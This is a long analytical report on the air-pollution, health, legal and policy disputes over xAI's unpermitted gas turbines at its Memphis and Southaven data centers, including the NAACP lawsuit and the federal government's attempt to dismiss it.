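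That September, Johnson (2026) reported in *Shelby County Health Department Seeks Permit Program Funding as Air Pollution Falls* that lower emissions had cut the department's revenue. A countywide emissions total is weak evidence about the air in any one neighborhood, and it leaves out Southaven, which is in Mississippi. At an October press conference, Justin Pearson disputed the department's claims about xAI's pollution, according to The Daily Memphian's *Justin J. Pearson disputes Health Department claims surrounding SpaceXAI's air pollution*.

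The Shelby County Health Department's *2026 Shelby County TN Ambient Air Monitoring Plan* adds ozone and carbon monoxide monitors at a new official site, Riverview, in southwest Memphis. They should provide better data on smog, but they can't settle the disputes over NO2 and fine particles because they don't measure either one.

### Did xAI cause the change?

Fu and Sun wrote that the rise in NO2 probably reflected both xAI and heavier use of TVA's gas-fired Allen power plant, and that motor vehicles may have contributed. Allen is across the street from the data center, so a satellite would have great difficulty telling how much of the large increase there came from xAI's turbines and how much came from the plant.

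xAI may also have contributed to Allen's pollution. TVA allocated 150 MW to the company in 2024, equal to about 13 percent of Allen's capacity. If the plant burned more gas to meet that demand, the data center caused some of the extra pollution, though its turbines did not.

The turbines very likely added to local air pollution, since they probably released NOx at a rate of hundreds of tons a year from a single site, but their share of that pollution is unknown. A useful test would be whether NO2 levels beside Colossus 1 fell after xAI removed the uncontrolled turbines in the summer of 2025, accounting for how much the Allen power plant was running.

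MCAP's results so far are better evidence that South Memphis has dirty air than that xAI caused the pollution. Its monitors started recording fine particles after the Colossus 1 turbines were gone, and it has no earlier readings for comparison. The highest readings came from a site near railroad tracks and industrial buildings, and CEEJH planned to study wind direction in a later report to trace the particles' source.

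Computer modeling avoids this problem by calculating the effect of one source alone. Such studies estimate how far the pollution will spread, how many people will breathe it and how much illness and death will follow, then put a dollar value on the harm. In February 2026, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) released a study by the consultancy Empower Analytics of the fine particles that xAI's 41 planned permanent turbines in Southaven would produce. SELC reported that they would cause tens of millions of dollars in health damages. The largest increases in pollution would be in Whitehaven and Westwood in Tennessee and in Horn Lake and Southaven in Mississippi, according to SELC (2026).

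Cohen (2026), in a letter asking xAI what it would do to reduce the harm, called the analysis "independent." That description is generous, since SELC released the analysis three days after sending xAI a notice of intent to sue on the NAACP's behalf. The method is standard and the forecast may well be right, but it covers turbines that xAI had yet to install, so it does not show how the company's existing turbines had affected the air.

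### Did people fall ill?

NOx can aggravate asthma and other lung diseases, which many people in southwest Memphis already have. The Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America (AAFA, 2025) urged the county to pause all the turbines and pointed out that Black children in Tennessee have more asthma, and more hospital stays for it, than white children. Adding a large source of NOx there very probably made some people's symptoms worse, but identifying those people is much harder.

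Residents' accounts show how hard it is to separate the turbines' effects from other causes. Easter Knox of Boxtown told TIME that she began smelling gas in 2024 and learned that year that she had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). COPD usually takes many years to develop, so the turbines are unlikely to have caused it, although they could have made it harder for her to breathe. Knox blamed the nearby oil refinery for the cancers that killed her father and brother. She compared the smell to rotten cabbage, which suggests sulfur compounds more than NOx. Gas companies add such compounds to natural gas so that people notice leaks, but refineries and sewage plants also emit them, and southwest Memphis has both.

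Austin Dalgo, the South Memphis doctor, went further than the other experts TIME quoted and said the turbines were causing "a public health crisis." He sees many patients with breathing problems at clinics within 15 miles of the data center, and he thinks NOx is making them worse. But a doctor usually cannot tell which source of pollution caused a patient's symptoms, and Dalgo said only that he "wouldn't be surprised" if some of the cases he had seen were directly related to the turbines.

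Hospital records would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could compare asthma visits in Boxtown before, during and after the turbines ran without pollution controls, and check whether similar neighborhoods farther away showed the same pattern. Even with a clear rise in visits, they could estimate only how many extra attacks occurred, and could not identify which patients had them.

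## What did observers conclude for AI infrastructure policy?

Regulators set limits in air permits before a plant starts running, partly because its effects are hard to trace afterward. They do not need proof that anyone has fallen ill. The gaps in the health evidence therefore mattered less to the policy debate than whether an AI company that wants power quickly should have to wait for a permit.

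### Permits before power

SELC argued that turbines like xAI's should need permits before they run, and its lawyers thought the law already required them. Former EPA officials who had commented on the Memphis turbines also thought so. In January 2026, the EPA issued a rule on gas turbines that supported this view. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, published by Earthjustice, describes the rule as requiring permits before turbines like xAI's can run. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, represents the NAACP alongside SELC, so it has an interest in that reading.

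The rule had little visible effect in Southaven, where xAI was generating power for Colossus 2. The company had installed 27 unpermitted turbines there by the end of 2025. It added six more by mid-April, according to the NAACP's filings, reported in Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down*. Nguyen (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* that the company had 69 by the end of July and agreed with the state to remove them all. On these counts, xAI installed more than half of the turbines after the EPA said they needed permits.

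xAI did have official support. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that its turbines would be exempt, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. SELC's Patrick Anderson told reporters that the exception was meant for much smaller machines, "like a backup diesel engine or something you might tow behind a car" (DeSoto County News carried the remark). He has the better of the argument about what the exception is for, but a company with a regulator's written assurance can at least say that it asked.

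The NAACP sued in April 2026, asking the court to declare that xAI broke the law, stop the turbines until they have permits and pollution controls, and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The maximum penalty for a single violation lasting a year would be about $45 million, or 0.2 percent of the $20 billion that xAI's Southaven data center is supposed to cost. If the court counted each of the original 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. Whether the law deters other companies may therefore depend on how the court counts violations.

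On October 30, Chief Judge Debra M. Brown refused to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under the federal rules that Mississippi's air plan adopts. According to Stan, she accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but said that view did not bind the court.

Brown did not decide whether xAI violated the Clean Air Act. On a motion to dismiss, a judge asks whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their factual claims were true. The NAACP still has to prove those claims, which may not be very hard. In a July brief summarized in MLex's *NAACP pushes for injunction against xAI's use of gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026), it argued that xAI had not meaningfully challenged the scale of the plant's pollution or the lack of a permit. xAI has now lost its main explanation for the missing permit, although the state's assurance could still help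 it when the court considers penalties.

In May, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the unpermitted pollution while the case continues. It told the court that its members near the plant were "losing sleep, spending less time in gardens." Brown had not ruled on the request by October 24, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026).

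xAI had shut off 11 of the turbines by the end of August 2026 (SuperTalk Mississippi, *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center*, 2026) and said that removing all of them would take a year (Campbell, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, 2026). The lawsuit may have hastened the shutdown, but the first turbines arrived in August 2025, so the state's 12-month limit would have started to run out in August 2026 anyway. If the court takes much longer to rule, few turbines will still be running for an injunction to stop.

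The case against relying on permits is that neighbors may get less than they want. On March 10, 2026, Mississippi's permit board voted unanimously to let xAI install 41 permanent turbines in Southaven. The turbines could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, which would make the site one of the largest fossil fuel power plants in the state, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. Hundreds of people had turned out to oppose the plan in February, and no resident spoke in favor of it at the board's meeting.

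The permit seems to have made the plant cleaner. In its application, xAI estimated that the 41 permanent turbines could emit about 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants a year. The NAACP estimated that the first 27 temporary turbines could emit 1,700 tons of NOx alone. Both figures are potential emissions, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

Opponents still appealed the permit. The NAACP objected that the state had not required offsets, which are cuts in pollution from other nearby plants to make up for what xAI adds. It said state rules required them because the Memphis area fails the federal smog standard. A few clean months in 2026 would not change that status. The board upheld the permit after a hearing on November 9 and 10, as Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*.

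### Who gets to enforce the law

A permit requirement is only useful if somebody enforces it. Mississippi had decided that xAI's temporary turbines needed no permits, and the EPA had not brought a case, so the NAACP's citizen suit was the only attempt to enforce the requirement in Southaven. The federal government tried to end that suit in June 2026.

In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. It argued that the Constitution gives the power to enforce federal law to the executive branch, which can therefore end a private suit seeking penalties for the U.S. Treasury. It also said the NAACP was threatening national security by trying to shut off power for AI that supports military operations.

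The evidence for the military argument came from Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, who said that Grok had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, according to Moltzen. In October, xAI also told a federal appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations," according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

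This is good evidence that the military uses Grok, but much weaker evidence that it needs these particular turbines. Stanley warned that limits on energy or spare computing capacity could impair future use, not that current operations would stop. Brown called the national security rationale irrelevant to the motion to dismiss. The rationale will probably matter more when she rules on the injunction, because judges have to consider the public interest before ordering a shutdown.

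The constitutional argument is broader because it would apply to any polluter, with or without a military customer. The department cited *Polansky*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court let the government dismiss a whistleblower's fraud suit over the whistleblower's objection. But whistleblowers bring those suits in the government's name, under a law that expressly lets the government dismiss them. Brown wrote that plaintiffs in citizen suits sue "on their own behalf, in their own name," and so do not exercise executive power.

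The judge's October 19 order let the EPA administrator join the case but not end it. She found that Congress let regulators block a citizen suit only by bringing their own enforcement case and pursuing it diligently. Her reading fits the law's purpose, because citizen suits would be a poor remedy for official inaction if the officials who declined to act could also cancel them.

The EPA's part in this is awkward because Administrator Lee Zeldin joined the motion in July, backing an effort to end the only lawsuit over unpermitted turbines in Southaven six months after his agency had issued its turbine rule. His joining corrected what *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) called an apparent mistake by the Justice Department. The Clean Air Act gives the right to intervene to the EPA's administrator, not to the government in general.

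The government had already appealed in September, before Brown issued a written ruling, treating her delay as a refusal. She called the appeal premature, and the Fifth Circuit appeals court denied a request to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On October 23, the government filed a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit, asking Brown to declare that the case cannot continue over the government's objection. A week later she rejected xAI's argument that citizen suits are unconstitutional, so the government's claim is unlikely to succeed in her court. An appeals court might disagree, although the Supreme Court declined in 2025 to hear two cases in which other companies had made xAI's argument, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

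### The case for speed

The main argument against delaying data centers is that the United States is in a race to build AI and would risk losing it. The White House took this position in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which called for faster permits for data centers and the power plants that supply them. It also proposed loosening environmental regulations that slow construction, including some under the Clean Air Act.

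xAI made a similar case in Mississippi, where it said that its permit would "unlock the power needed for the next era of AI innovation," according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI's Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines* (2026). The state had its own reasons to hurry. In a letter that the Justice Department cited, Governor Tate Reeves warned that a forced shutdown would cause "an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy."

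Judging by how long its Memphis permit took, xAI would have been delayed by roughly four months if it had waited for the permit before running turbines, while a grid connection can take years. The company applied in January 2025 and received the permit on July 2, less than six months later. If it had applied when the chamber announced the project in June 2024, the same timetable would have produced a permit around the end of that year. It was running turbines by August 2024.

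Four months may matter a great deal to a company trying to catch up with OpenAI. That is a reason to process permits faster, which would shorten the wait and keep the pollution controls, and campaigners would have little reason to object. The disagreement is over whether officials should save time by dropping the controls or the public comment period.

In Southaven, xAI still faced delays after its permit was approved. The board approved the permanent turbines in March 2026, but the company kept adding temporary ones, installing 36 between mid-April and the end of July. Not enough of the permanent plant was running yet, and faster permitting can do little to shorten the time it takes to build a power station.

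xAI may no longer be an unusual case. In July 2026, E&E News ran an article by Miranda Willson about dozens of data centers skipping what its headline called "time-consuming" permits. That lends some support to SELC's warning that other companies were watching Memphis. It does not show that they were copying xAI, because the same shortage of grid power could have led them to the same idea. Nor is skipping a lengthy permit always illegal. A plant that accepts a limit on its emissions, for example, can often qualify for a simpler one.

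With onsite generation, the data center also pays for its own power plant, an advantage that critics tend to overlook. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that officials at the utility Entergy in neighboring Louisiana have backed away from promises that customers would not pay for the multibillion-dollar power infrastructure behind another huge data center. Moving every data center onto the grid would spare people who live beside the turbines but could raise electricity bills for people far away. Onsite turbines with permits and modern controls avoid the worst of both problems, though they still burn gas.

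### Secrecy and the neighbors' share

The complaint about secrecy came up again two years after the chamber's nondisclosure agreements. In August 2026, Memphis councilman JB Smiley Jr. said he had learned from social media that xAI was already building a fourth data center on land it owned. He complained at a council meeting that neither the council nor residents had known about it, according to *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk's xAI calls 'home'* (Wittenberg, 2026).

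Economic development officials have reason to keep early talks quiet, since a rival city might outbid them. A company building on its own land can also argue, as the chamber did in 2024, that it owes nobody an announcement. Neither argument is very convincing once construction has started, because by then no other city can take the project away and the public utility still has to plan for a very large new customer.

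Disclosure rules would have let the Memphis council bargain before xAI committed to the site, when a city has the most leverage, though they would not have kept the company out. The paused wastewater plant, which xAI promised without a binding agreement, is an example of what a city can lose by waiting.

The ordinance that reserves a quarter of the city's property taxes from xAI for nearby neighborhoods is the closest thing to a guaranteed local benefit. A quarter of everything xAI owed the city and county in 2025 would be about $8 million, but the neighborhoods' share would be smaller because the ordinance covers only the city's taxes. The amount should grow quickly if xAI's taxes rise as the company expects.

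The fund is a sensible policy for a city that has already accepted the project, because without it the neighborhoods nearest the turbines would have no special claim on the money. It has two weaknesses as a model for other places. It pays for pothole repairs and housing whether or not the air is clean, so it gives xAI no reason to pollute less. It also ties local services to the company's continued presence, which could make officials more reluctant to enforce the rules against it. Justin Pearson's comparison to a bribe is unfair to residents who want the money, but he was right that compensation does not replace pollution controls.

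The ordinance also does not apply across the state line. Memphis taxes the Colossus 2 building in Whitehaven, but the turbines that power it are in Mississippi, where the city has no say over permits and other governments collect the tax.

### Local control

Smiley responded to the fourth data center by proposing a moratorium that would have paused approvals of new data centers until the city could consider new zoning rules. The proposal exempted xAI's existing sites. On October 20, the council voted down a one-year version and passed a shorter one, according to CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* (2026).

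A pause gives officials time to write the zoning rules that Memphis lacked in 2024. But the moratorium came too late to affect the turbines at Colossus 1, and it doesn't apply in Southaven, where Musk announced two more data centers within about two weeks of the vote. The chamber had warned from the start that xAI could build in Mississippi instead. The announcement shows how little one city can do alone when a company can build in another a few miles away. It doesn't prove that the moratorium drove xAI to Southaven, since the company already had a large site there.

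On November 3, voters across the United States overwhelmingly rejected data center projects and initiatives, according to Harress.

Voters were deciding about data centers in their own communities, and might well have voted the same way if xAI had never come to Memphis. The results are also a poor guide to national opinion, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry. A town's no vote does not reduce the demand for computing, and some of the projects will move to places with weaker rules or a greater need for the tax revenue, as Memphis had in 2024.
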